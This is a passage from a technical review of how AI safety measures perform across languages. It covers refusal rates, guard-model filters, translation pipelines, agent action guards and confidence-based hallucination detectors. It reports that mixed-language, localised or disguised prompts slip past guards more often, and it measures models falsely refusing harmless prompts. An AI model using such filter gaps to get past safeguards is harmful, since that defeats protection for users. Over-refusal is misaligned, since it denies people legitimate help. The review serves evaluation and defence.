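| English, set in Korea | 63.7% | 25.4% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, set in Korea | 68.2% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

In Korean, the closed models refused about 5 points more of the harmful prompts and about 4 points more of the harmless ones. The normal distributions from the earlier example of shifted scores help interpret this, assuming a model refuses when a hidden score passes a threshold. The closed models' refusal rates in English imply that harmful and harmless prompts are 1.76 standard deviations apart. If switching to Korean only shifted all the scores upwards, by enough to raise false refusals to 11.3%, the models would refuse about 71% of harmful prompts. They refused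 only 65.9%, so the separation also shrank slightly, to about 1.62 standard deviations. For the open models, the same calculation predicts 27.1%, very close to the observed 26.5%. These estimates are rough because each column pools several models, but most of the increase in refusals looks like general caution about Korean rather than better recognition of harm.

Refusals explain only part of the lower harm scores. When Lee and colleagues looked only at responses that were not refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean. The Korean responses may simply have been less useful, which would also hurt honest users.

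The setting of a prompt also affected refusals, separately from its language. The closed models refused 10.9% of harmless English prompts about Korean places and institutions, nearly as high a rate as for prompts in Korean. The comparison is imperfect because only about half the tasks have a version set in Korea. Individual cases suggest that the script can matter too. Mistral Large 3 responded cautiously to the names of Korean criminal groups in Korean letters but failed to recognise the same names in Latin letters.

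None of the four Korean models combined a low harm score with a low rate of false refusals. Solar Open, from the Korean company Upstage, had one of the lower harm scores but the highest rate of false refusals of any model, about 19%. The other three rarely refused harmless prompts, but their harm scores were above the median.

All these rates are higher than an ordinary Korean user would experience. The harmless prompts are hard negatives, written to fall close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, and everyday messages rarely come near it. The relative increase is more informative because, if it also holds for ordinary messages, Korean users meet 60% more false refusals than English speakers do, however low the English rate.

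Detecting a small increase in false refusals takes many prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses 200 harmless prompts in each of six languages, English and five from India, as its baseline for false refusals. Lee and colleagues found a 4.3-point rise in closed models, from 7.0% to 11.3%. With one response to each of 200 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points if the two samples are independent, so a rise of this size would usually not be statistically significant. Using the same prompts in both languages helps, and so does running several models or several responses per prompt.

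Prompt format can also distort refusal counts. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a test in 12 Indian languages where asking for output in a fixed data format raised the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks. An operator who saw only the refusal count would have thought the model had become safer.

### Changing how readily a model refuses

Refusal has no threshold that an operator can adjust for one language, but there are substitutes, the easiest of which is an instruction in the prompt. In *All Languages Matter*, the best results were in Russian, where adding simple prompts cut the unsafe rate from 13.0% to 2.7%. Those results are for models from 2023, and an instruction to be more careful may well make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

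*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* takes another approach, altering the model's weights directly without further training. On Llama 3.2-1B, this reduced unsafe responses across eight languages by an average of about 34 out of 313 per language. Unsafe responses fell from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese and from 61 to 27 in Chinese. In Bengali they fell only from 179 to 144, which leaves 46% of responses unsafe, and in Hebrew they rose from 109 to 115. Testing the edit only in Chinese and Vietnamese would have missed the slight decline in safety in Hebrew.

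## Guard models that filter text

An operator can replace or retune a guard model without touching the chatbot behind it, so guards are easier to adapt to a new language than trained refusals. They still do worse outside English, though not all in the same way. The small version of HaloGuard flags more than two-thirds of harmless prompts in its Indic test data. Several other guards flag too little outside English and miss harmful prompts, according to *SingGuard* (2026). Many papers publish only a combined score, which hides which of the two errors grew. (Some filters, such as OMNIGuard, read a model's activations instead of text, which makes them probes.)

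### How a guard is built and run

Developers build a guard model by training an existing language model on a large set of prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's Qwen team collected 1.19 million examples and had several of its own models vote on most of the labels, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team also wrote pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the words they share as a sign of danger.

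Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights until it gives a high probability to the correct verdict for each example. The guard's score is the probability of its verdict word. To get it, the guard computes a raw value z for every token that could begin the verdict and applies the softmax function:

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard adapted to Taiwan, uses this score. Without it, a guard outputs the likelier verdict, and the operator has no threshold to adjust. Qwen3Guard offers a coarse alternative, a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. HaloGuard's developers instead calibrate a threshold for each category of harm on held-out data.

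A guard model's probabilities are not always reliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers tested but gave comparatively many wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence. An operator therefore has to measure the error rates at a given threshold and cannot infer them from the score.

Most papers summarise those error rates as F1, usually on a scale from 0 to 100:

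F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful cases the guard flags, FP the number of harmless cases it flags, and FN the number of harmful cases it misses. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a guard that flags 98 of the harmful prompts and 47 of the harmless ones has an F1 of 80. A guard that flags 70 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones has the same score. A table of F1 scores would not show that the first guard would frustrate ordinary users and the second would let through almost a third of the harmful prompts.

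### Training on translated data

The most direct way to extend a guard to more languages is to translate its training data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Korean. They used two open translation models to translate WildGuardMix, an English set of labelled prompts and responses, producing 1.47 million examples. Each translation kept the label of its English original. They then added 0.43 million real conversations between people and chatbots, labelled by GPT-4o, for a total of 1.91 million examples, and fine-tuned three open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

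Three people checked the translations by rating each of 50 examples per language. They scored the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and translation rarely changed their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful. But the raters agreed only moderately with one another about which texts were harmful, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of any guard's measured error therefore reflects disagreement about what counts as harm.

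On the 29,000 examples of their own test set, PolyGuardPrompts, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard reached an F1 of 87.1 for harmful prompts, compared with 68.0 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. On test sets from other groups it was better in English than elsewhere:

| Test set | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, other languages | Llama Guard 3, English | Llama Guard 3, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
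| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| RTP-LX (toxic text) | 91.3 | 83.2 | 48.5 | 44.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 |

Nearly every guard in the comparison lost half its score or more on XSafety, so part of that drop probably comes from the test set. These are all F1 scores, but Kumar and colleagues also give detection rates for some collections of toxic text: 85% in English, 84% in Portuguese, 65% in Ukrainian and 46% in Thai. The collections differ in content as well as language, but the rate was lower in Thai, which is one of PolyGuard's training languages, than in Ukrainian, which is not, so translated training data does not guarantee a high detection rate. This test cannot measure false alarms because it contains only toxic text.

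Better translations may not help much. When Kumar and colleagues removed the examples with poor translations, one of their models generally improved and another generally got worse. They say their method does not extend to low-resource languages because the models available to translate and label the data are not good enough.

HaloGuard's developers went further and translated their data into 46 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives both error rates, which few other guard papers do. These are the results for the version with 0.8 billion parameters:

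| Language group | False alarms | Missed harmful prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 |

The paper compares these false alarm rates with 4.3% in English, but that figure comes from different, easier test sets. In the paper's table, most language groups have rates similar to English, and two have far worse rates. The overall averages match what the PolyGuardPrompts test set would produce. Hindi is its only Indic language and Thai its only Southeast Asian one, so the two worse groups probably contain one language each.

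Both error rates rose in those two groups, so changing the threshold cannot restore both. Under the simple model of two normal distributions from the earlier section, harmless and harmful prompts are about 3.5 standard deviations apart in English and 1.1 apart in the Indic group. If the threshold were raised until false alarms fell back to 22%, the guard would detect about 63% of harmful Indic prompts. F1 understates the problem. The figures imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 60, not far below HaloGuard's 66.

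The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in these languages, but by their own figures, harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the guard does well. The cause remains unknown, and the larger version of HaloGuard, with 4 billion parameters, still flags 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts.

About 8% of HaloGuard's training data is in low-resource African languages, but the paper includes no test results for those languages. The developers normally used a language model to check whether translated training data kept the harmful intent of the original. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

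### Training on a few languages

A developer can also train a guard on a few languages and rely on the underlying model to carry what it learned over to others. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried this for 100 languages. They work at Repello AI, the company that built the guard. Their method has five steps:

1. Translate MultiJail's prompts into 100 languages.
2. Run the translations through XLM-R, an open model trained on text in 100 languages, and average its activations to get one point per language.
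3. Group the 100 points into 8 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together.
4. Pick one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster, 13 in all.
5. Translate a labelled English safety set of about 30,000 examples into those languages, and fine-tune XLM-R on the result to output safe or unsafe.

The larger model has about 0.5 billion parameters. Bansal and Mishra tested it in 11 languages that are not in the training set and that they classify as low-resource. Their classification is unusual because it treats Swahili and Tamil as high-resource and Thai as low-resource. The first column of figures gives the average F1 over six test sets, and the other two give scores on individual sets.

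| Language | Average | JBB-Behaviors | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 78.1 | 85.2 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 | 82.6 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 | 79.8 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
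| Pashto | 83.7 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 | 78.0 |

The almost perfect transfer in the averages is misleading because three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam2K) contain only harmful requests, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm on them. On JBB-Behaviors, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, the gap between English and Thai is 9.5 points. The Thai score of 68.6 is only 1.9 points above the 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging every request. Bansal and Mishra attribute the low average in Icelandic to its complex word forms, which the tokenizer breaks into many pieces.

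The paper reports transfer between clusters for only two of the eight. In the Indic cluster, a model trained on Hindi averaged 86.3 and one trained on Chinese averaged 82.7. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, the model trained on Chinese was only slightly ahead, 85.8 to 85.1. Training on both languages beat training on either alone in both clusters (87.6 and 87.4), so training on varied languages may matter as much as training on a closely related one.

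The choice of training language mattered more when one of the options was a low-resource language. Across 15 Indic languages, a model trained on Hindi averaged 85.6, one trained on Kannada 84.8, and one trained on Sindhi, which is low-resource, 78.0. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored slightly higher than a model trained on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6). In Assamese, it scored less than a point below a model trained on Assamese.

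These results all come from machine-translated tests, which are probably too easy. Du and colleagues gave 25 models the same questions in a human translation and in one made by a language model, and the models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. On toxic text that people had translated into Swahili, accuracy was 37 points lower than in English. CREST's results were also less convincing on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culture-specific cases that had not been translated for the test, where the larger model scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4.

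Qwen3Guard also depends on transfer, although its developers advertise support for 119 languages and dialects. Thirteen languages make up 94% of its training data, and Chinese and English account for almost half. The developers translated material into 15 additional languages, so most of the 119 probably had few or no safety examples.

### Translating the input into English

The remaining option is to leave the guard in English and translate the user's message. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system in which a language detector sends English text straight to the guard and everything else to a version of mBART fine-tuned to translate many languages into English. If a message mixes languages, the system translates the parts one at a time. The guard then takes the English text and outputs its reasoning, a label and, for unsafe text, a category of harm.

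Bansal and Mishra provide a small direct comparison of original text and English translations on IndicSafe, a set of prompts labelled according to Indian norms. Their larger CREST model had an F1 of 81.8 on the original text and 84.9 on the translation. Translation also allows the use of stronger guards that don't support the original languages, and PolyGuard reached 91.4 on the translated prompts, almost 10 points above CREST on the original text. Bansal and Mishra report only F1 for this comparison, so the gain could come from fewer missed cases, fewer false alarms or both.

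Better evidence about thresholds comes from a study of ordinary requests, such as asking for the time. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 such requests to three commercial classifiers in 51 languages and accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. Among requests that a classifier got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. Translating the input into English cut this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to keep errors at 5%, the classifiers still handled more requests in English, even after translation. Translation seems to remove most of the shift in confidence scores, but not all of the loss in how well those scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

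Translating a message before a safety filter checks it can remove the harmful content the filter is meant to detect. HaloGuard's developers had to screen for translations that softened a harmful request, cleaned up its language, hedged the user's intent or only summarized the request. They were translating out of English, but a model translating into English could make the same changes. Sometimes the translator translated its own instructions instead of the text, or refused to translate. Refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language. The operator of a live filter has to decide how to handle messages the translator refuses, because letting them through unchecked would give attackers a way past the filter.

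A translator may also be bad at a language. Kumar and colleagues translated 1,725 English prompts into Hindi with TowerInstruct, which does not support Hindi, and GPT-4o rated 1,691 of the translations bad. It rated only 69 bad when they used NLLB, which covers more languages. Even a fluent translation can lose local slang, allusions and coded insults. None of these studies gives separate rates of false alarms and missed harmful prompts for a translate-then-classify filter in a low-resource language, so its main risk remains unmeasured. Translation also adds delay and cost to every message.

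### Guards from the large developers

RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages translated and adapted by native speakers, offers the widest comparison by language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for ten of them by name. In the table below, a dash means none of the studies discussed here gives an official number of languages.

| Guard | Developer | Languages claimed | F1 in English | Lowest F1 in a named language |
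|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Meta | 8 | 50.0 | 46.2 (Italian) |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Meta | – | 37.6 | 29.5 (Spanish) |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | Google | – | 75.8 | 50.9 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, strict | Alibaba | 119 | 92.1 | 75.3 (Indonesian) |

WildGuard, trained mostly on English, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The low scores for Meta's guards have little to do with language, since Llama Guard 4 did better in Japanese (50.2) than in English. RTP-LX consists of insults and other toxic speech, which a guard built to catch requests for dangerous help may ignore by design. HaloGuard's developers left RTP-LX out of their tests for that reason.

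Papers can also report very different scores for the same guard on the same test set. On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 85 according to *OpenGuardrails*, 79 according to *BabelSafe* and 52 according to *SingGuard*. Differences in mode, prompt selection and the cutoff for calling a text toxic may explain the gaps, so buyers should be careful when comparing scores across papers.

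None of the ten named languages is low-resource under the Common Crawl tiers. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports a small test that includes Swahili. Two guards judged responses to 50 MultiJail prompts per language. A Qwen guard agreed with human labels on 100% of responses in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. A guard built on Google's Gemma agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. With 50 cases, the true agreement rate behind the 70% could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The human labellers read the responses in Korean translation, so they may have missed some harm too.

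Nvidia and OpenAI have newer guards, but their results are pooled across languages. Nvidia's test set covers 12 languages. *Exstill* (2026), a company paper about a rival guard, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models on benchmarks in six widely used languages. On one measure of false alarms, the three models flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless items.

*BabelSafe* has the most useful results on localised prompts because it reports detection and false alarms separately. It takes safety rules from regulations in 13 language settings and uses prompts generated directly in each language. The simple prompts state a request plainly, while the localised ones add regional institutions and context, and present harmful requests as official or professional enquiries.

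| Guard | Detection, simple | False alarms, simple | Detection, localised | False alarms, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (Nvidia) | 59% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |

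Detection fell for every guard except omni-moderation, which already detected almost nothing, and false alarms fell as well. This is consistent with a general drop in scores, though the table alone can't show how much detection a lower threshold would recover. Local references are only part of the explanation, since the localised prompts are also better disguised and English is one of the 13 settings. Many of the rules concern the duties of AI developers, which most guards were never trained to enforce, while gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with every prompt. The table therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a guard's results on plain requests are a poor guide to its results on disguised requests in a local setting.

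Training on local material may help. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on both general and culture-specific prompts in Indian languages. Its F1 was 86.8 on the general prompts and slightly lower, at 85.1, on the culture-specific ones. Here again, F1 does not show whether the guard missed more harmful prompts, flagged more harmless ones, or both.

### Mixed-language text

Many people mix languages within a message, and Hindi mixed with English is common enough to have a name, Hinglish. Each translation in HaloGuard's training data is in a single language, and its developers list mixed text as a gap. Attackers can also mix languages on purpose. The CSRT benchmark rewrites MultiJail's requests so that each prompt combines several languages.

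Kumar and colleagues compared guards' scores on the mixed prompts with their scores on the English originals. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 to 88.6, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 80. The F1 of MD-Judge, a guard trained mainly on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. CREST's larger model scored 92.5 on the mixed prompts, in a test by its own developers.

Some recent guards did worse. According to *BabelSafe*, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 77 on MultiJail in separate languages and 56 on CSRT, while gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell from 80 to 63. Because nearly all of these prompts are harmful, a lower F1 mostly means that the guard missed more of them. If every prompt counts as harmful, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from about 63% to 39%.

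Mixed-language prompts can be easier for a guard model to classify than full translations. On Aegis, another safety dataset, PolyGuard scored 87.9 in English, 85.1 on mixed text and 83.0 on full translations, perhaps because the remaining English words helped it classify the mixed text.

### An English threshold in other languages

The most direct test of a guard calibrated in English would set its threshold for a chosen false alarm rate on English data, then measure the false alarm and miss rates in other languages at the same threshold. No published study of a text filter seems to do exactly this. HaloGuard's results are close, but the paper does not give the language of the data used to set the thresholds.

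Du and colleagues set thresholds in English for models that answer multiple-choice questions, some of them about harmful content. The threshold set for 95% correct answers in English gave only 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. These figures combine safety questions with general knowledge and other tasks, and do not separate false alarms from missed harm. Results may be worse for safety questions than for the average task, because in Swahili the models' accuracy on them fell by 15 points while their confidence fell much less.

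Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured both errors at an unchanged cutoff. They studied guards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a payment, before it happens. The guard reads the user's request, the agent's work so far and the proposed action. For 1,220 labelled actions, they translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else in English, so any systematic change in the verdicts had to come from the language of the request. Most of the 19 guards used a default cutoff score of 0.5, not one tuned on English data. The table shows changes from English, in percentage points.

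| Guard | False alarms, German | False alarms, Amharic | Detection, German | Detection, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.3 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions, and every statistically significant loss of detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. Gemini was perfectly stable because it judged the action without regard to the user's request, giving the same verdicts even when the request was missing.

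These changes are small compared with HaloGuard's in the Indic group, probably because most of what the guards read was still in English, which also makes this a test of mixed-language input. The extra changes in verdict occurred mainly where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, which suggests that some guards react to the mismatch between the two languages. A few long requests caused most of the changes. With one request in Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of actions, up from 12%. An operator who saw only the average over all 58 requests in the test would miss a failure like that, although the user who wrote the request would notice it.

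## Confidence scores and hallucination detectors

Most confidence scores are worse at catching a model's wrong answers in low-resource languages than in English. Part of the loss is miscalibration, which an operator can mostly repair with a few hundred labelled answers in the language. The rest occurs because the scores rank right answers above wrong ones less reliably, which rescaling does not fix.

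### Four ways to score an answer

The cheapest score comes from token probabilities. A model gives each token of its answer a probability pₜ, and the usual score is their geometric mean over the n tokens:

confidence = exp( (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ )

In a multiple-choice question, the score is simply the probability of the chosen option.

Stated confidence is a number that the model gives when asked, so it needs no access to probabilities. A variant, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether its answer is true. A model's final answer may omit doubts that appeared in its reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that questioned the wording of a Swahili problem and considered other readings in its reasoning, but showed no sign of doubt in its final answer.

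Agreement between several answers to the same question is the third source. One such method, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on, and computes

entropy = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) log₂ P(Cₖ)

If ten equally probable answers all name one city, the entropy is 0. If five name one city and five name another, the entropy is 1, and the answer is suspect. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs many answers, and it depends on software that recognises paraphrases. If that software is weak in a language, it may treat answers that mean the same thing as different, which makes the entropy too high.

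The fourth kind is a probe for correctness, which its developers train on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. (Harmfulness probes work in the same way with different labels.)

A method can do well on the standard measures without examining the answer at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score based only on how hard each question was. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83. Such a score would be good enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it could not distinguish a true answer from a fabricated one to the same question. They then tested ten real methods on 11 models, using English question sets, and most of the methods had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings.

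### Abstaining, escalating and flagging

When confidence is low, an application can decline to answer, pass the request to a person or a stronger model, or show the answer with a warning that it may be fabricated. A detector built to trigger this warning is usually called a hallucination detector, although in most studies a "hallucination" is any wrong answer.

Two figures describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of requests it handles automatically, and selective error is the error rate among those. Together with accuracy they give the share of requests that the model got right but the system passed on anyway:

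correct but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

In an example from Yao and colleagues, gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker gets an automatic reply. Over 1,000 requests, the system needlessly deferred 22% in English and 32% in Swahili. Selective error stayed low, at no more than 8.2% in any of the 51 languages, so a developer who monitored only errors would not notice the difference in deferrals.

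Developers can also instruct a model to abstain. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. Every model abstained much more often when the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable. With this prompt, the models built to be multilingual caught unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they rejected solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English.

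### A French probe in five other languages

Labels are scarce in most languages, so a probe that works in languages it was not trained on would be valuable. Kyriakou and colleagues built one for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Unlike a probe that reads a single layer, it learns how much weight to give each one. If h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the probe computes

α_ℓ = exp(w_ℓ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

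h̄ = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ

confidence = σ( v·h̄ + b )

The weights α are positive and add up to 1, so h̄ is a weighted average of the layers. The values of w, v and b are learned during training.

The probe can use the activations at the last token of either the question or the answer. Using the question gives a score before the model writes anything, so an application could escalate early. Using the answer usually gives a higher AUROC. For Qwen3 in French, AUROC was 0.82 with the answer and 0.73 with the question.

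Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe on French and tested it in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. One of their two question sets was MKQA, which has short factual questions that people translated from English. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. It matched the human labels on 90% of a sample, but was less reliable in Japanese, where nearly all its errors were correct answers marked wrong. These are the MKQA results for the probe that reads the answer:

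| Test language | Qwen3: answers right | Qwen3: AUROC | Qwen3: ECE | Llama: answers right | Llama: AUROC | Llama: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 38% | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 24% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% | 0.78 | 0.11 |
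| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 14% | 0.77 | 0.49 |

They repeated the experiment with every combination of training and test language. The probes generally ranked answers less well when the test language was more distant from the training language, and they transferred best between languages of the same family and script. However, Qwen3's French probe ranked answers better in Russian than in English, and Llama's French probe did about equally well in all five languages it was not trained on.

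The largest drop was for Qwen3 in Japanese, from 0.82 to 0.64. A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 on the same questions, so the activations contain the information but the French probe does not detect it. Training on labelled Japanese answers would recover the lost performance, while changing the threshold would not.

Calibration changed less regularly. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute much of the change to the models' lower accuracy in languages such as Russian and Japanese, which is the base-rate change described earlier. If a probe's confidence averages 38% in a language where only 12% of answers are right, the 26-point gap means its ECE must be at least 0.26, even if every right answer scores above every wrong one.

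Lower accuracy can't explain the worst result in the table, though, which is an ECE of 0.54 for Llama in Spanish. Llama answered 24% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 27% in French. By the Bayes calculation used earlier for Japanese, that difference should lower a confidence of 70% only to about 67%. If the probe was too confident throughout, its average confidence in Spanish was about 78%. Its AUROC was still 0.77, so the error is mostly a shift in the scores, and rescaling should correct most of it. The error was also hard to predict, because the ECE for the same model and language was only 0.12 on the other question set (part of Global-MMLU, a translated general-knowledge exam).

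None of the six languages is low-resource, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect transfer to be worse in languages with less training data or a different script. The results are probably an upper limit on how well such a probe would work in Amharic or Khmer.

They also compared the French probe with methods that need no training. These are the results for Qwen3 on MKQA:

| Method | AUROC, Spanish | AUROC, Russian | AUROC, Japanese | ECE, Spanish | ECE, Russian | ECE, Japanese |
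|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| French probe | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

P(True) has the lowest ECE but is useless here. In Spanish and Russian, it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Its ECE nearly equals the model's accuracy in each language, as it would if the method gave every answer a confidence near zero. Token probabilities have a very high ECE but rank answers well in all three languages. If rescaled using some labelled Japanese answers, they would be a better choice in Japanese than the French probe.

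### Hallucination detectors in Bengali and Urdu

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested lower-resource languages in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and classed Bengali and Urdu as resource-poor. In three of the tasks, the model has to name a place's capital, the country it is in, or its official language. The other two tasks use multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities from Global-MMLU, which does not cover Urdu.

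Their main detector is a small neural network that reads activations from the model's last layer at the first token of the answer. They trained a separate detector for each task and language on 80% of the data, or about 2,000 labelled answers. To compare it with the model, they define the task performance to hallucination ratio (TPHR) for a language L:

TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy in English − accuracy in L| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in L| )

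A TPHR of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points. At 1, accuracy changed ten times as much. The results for Bengali, averaged over the four models, were:

| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali | TPHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.70 |
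| Science | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Humanities | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

On the factual tasks, the models lost nearly two-thirds of their accuracy in Bengali, while the detectors' performance barely dropped. Results were similar in Urdu, where model accuracy fell by 53% to 66% and detector AUROC changed by between −11% and +4%. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is easier because it requires only a yes-or-no decision, while the model must choose each word from a huge vocabulary.

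The results on the exam questions are less encouraging once chance is taken into account, which TPHR does not do. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and, with four options, an accuracy of 25%. In the humanities, accuracy fell from 41 points above chance in English to 17 in Bengali, and AUROC fell from 0.29 above chance to 0.12. Both lost about 60% of their margin over chance, so by this measure the detectors degraded as much as the models. TPHR also uses absolute values, so a detector that improves gets the same score as one that worsens by the same amount.

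The labels are imperfect too. Datta and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate the factual questions, and about 90% of the translations in a checked sample were correct. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. This rule matched human judgments in over 95% of English cases and over 88% of cases in the other languages. Some answers labeled as hallucinations in Bengali and Urdu are therefore correct answers with variant spellings. These errors make the loss of accuracy look larger, and a detector may partly be learning to predict spelling.

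The robustness also depends on training the detector in the language where it will run. Datta and colleagues tested this with a version that reads the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. These are its AUROC values on the capitals task, averaged over the models:

| Detector trained on | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
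| The test language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

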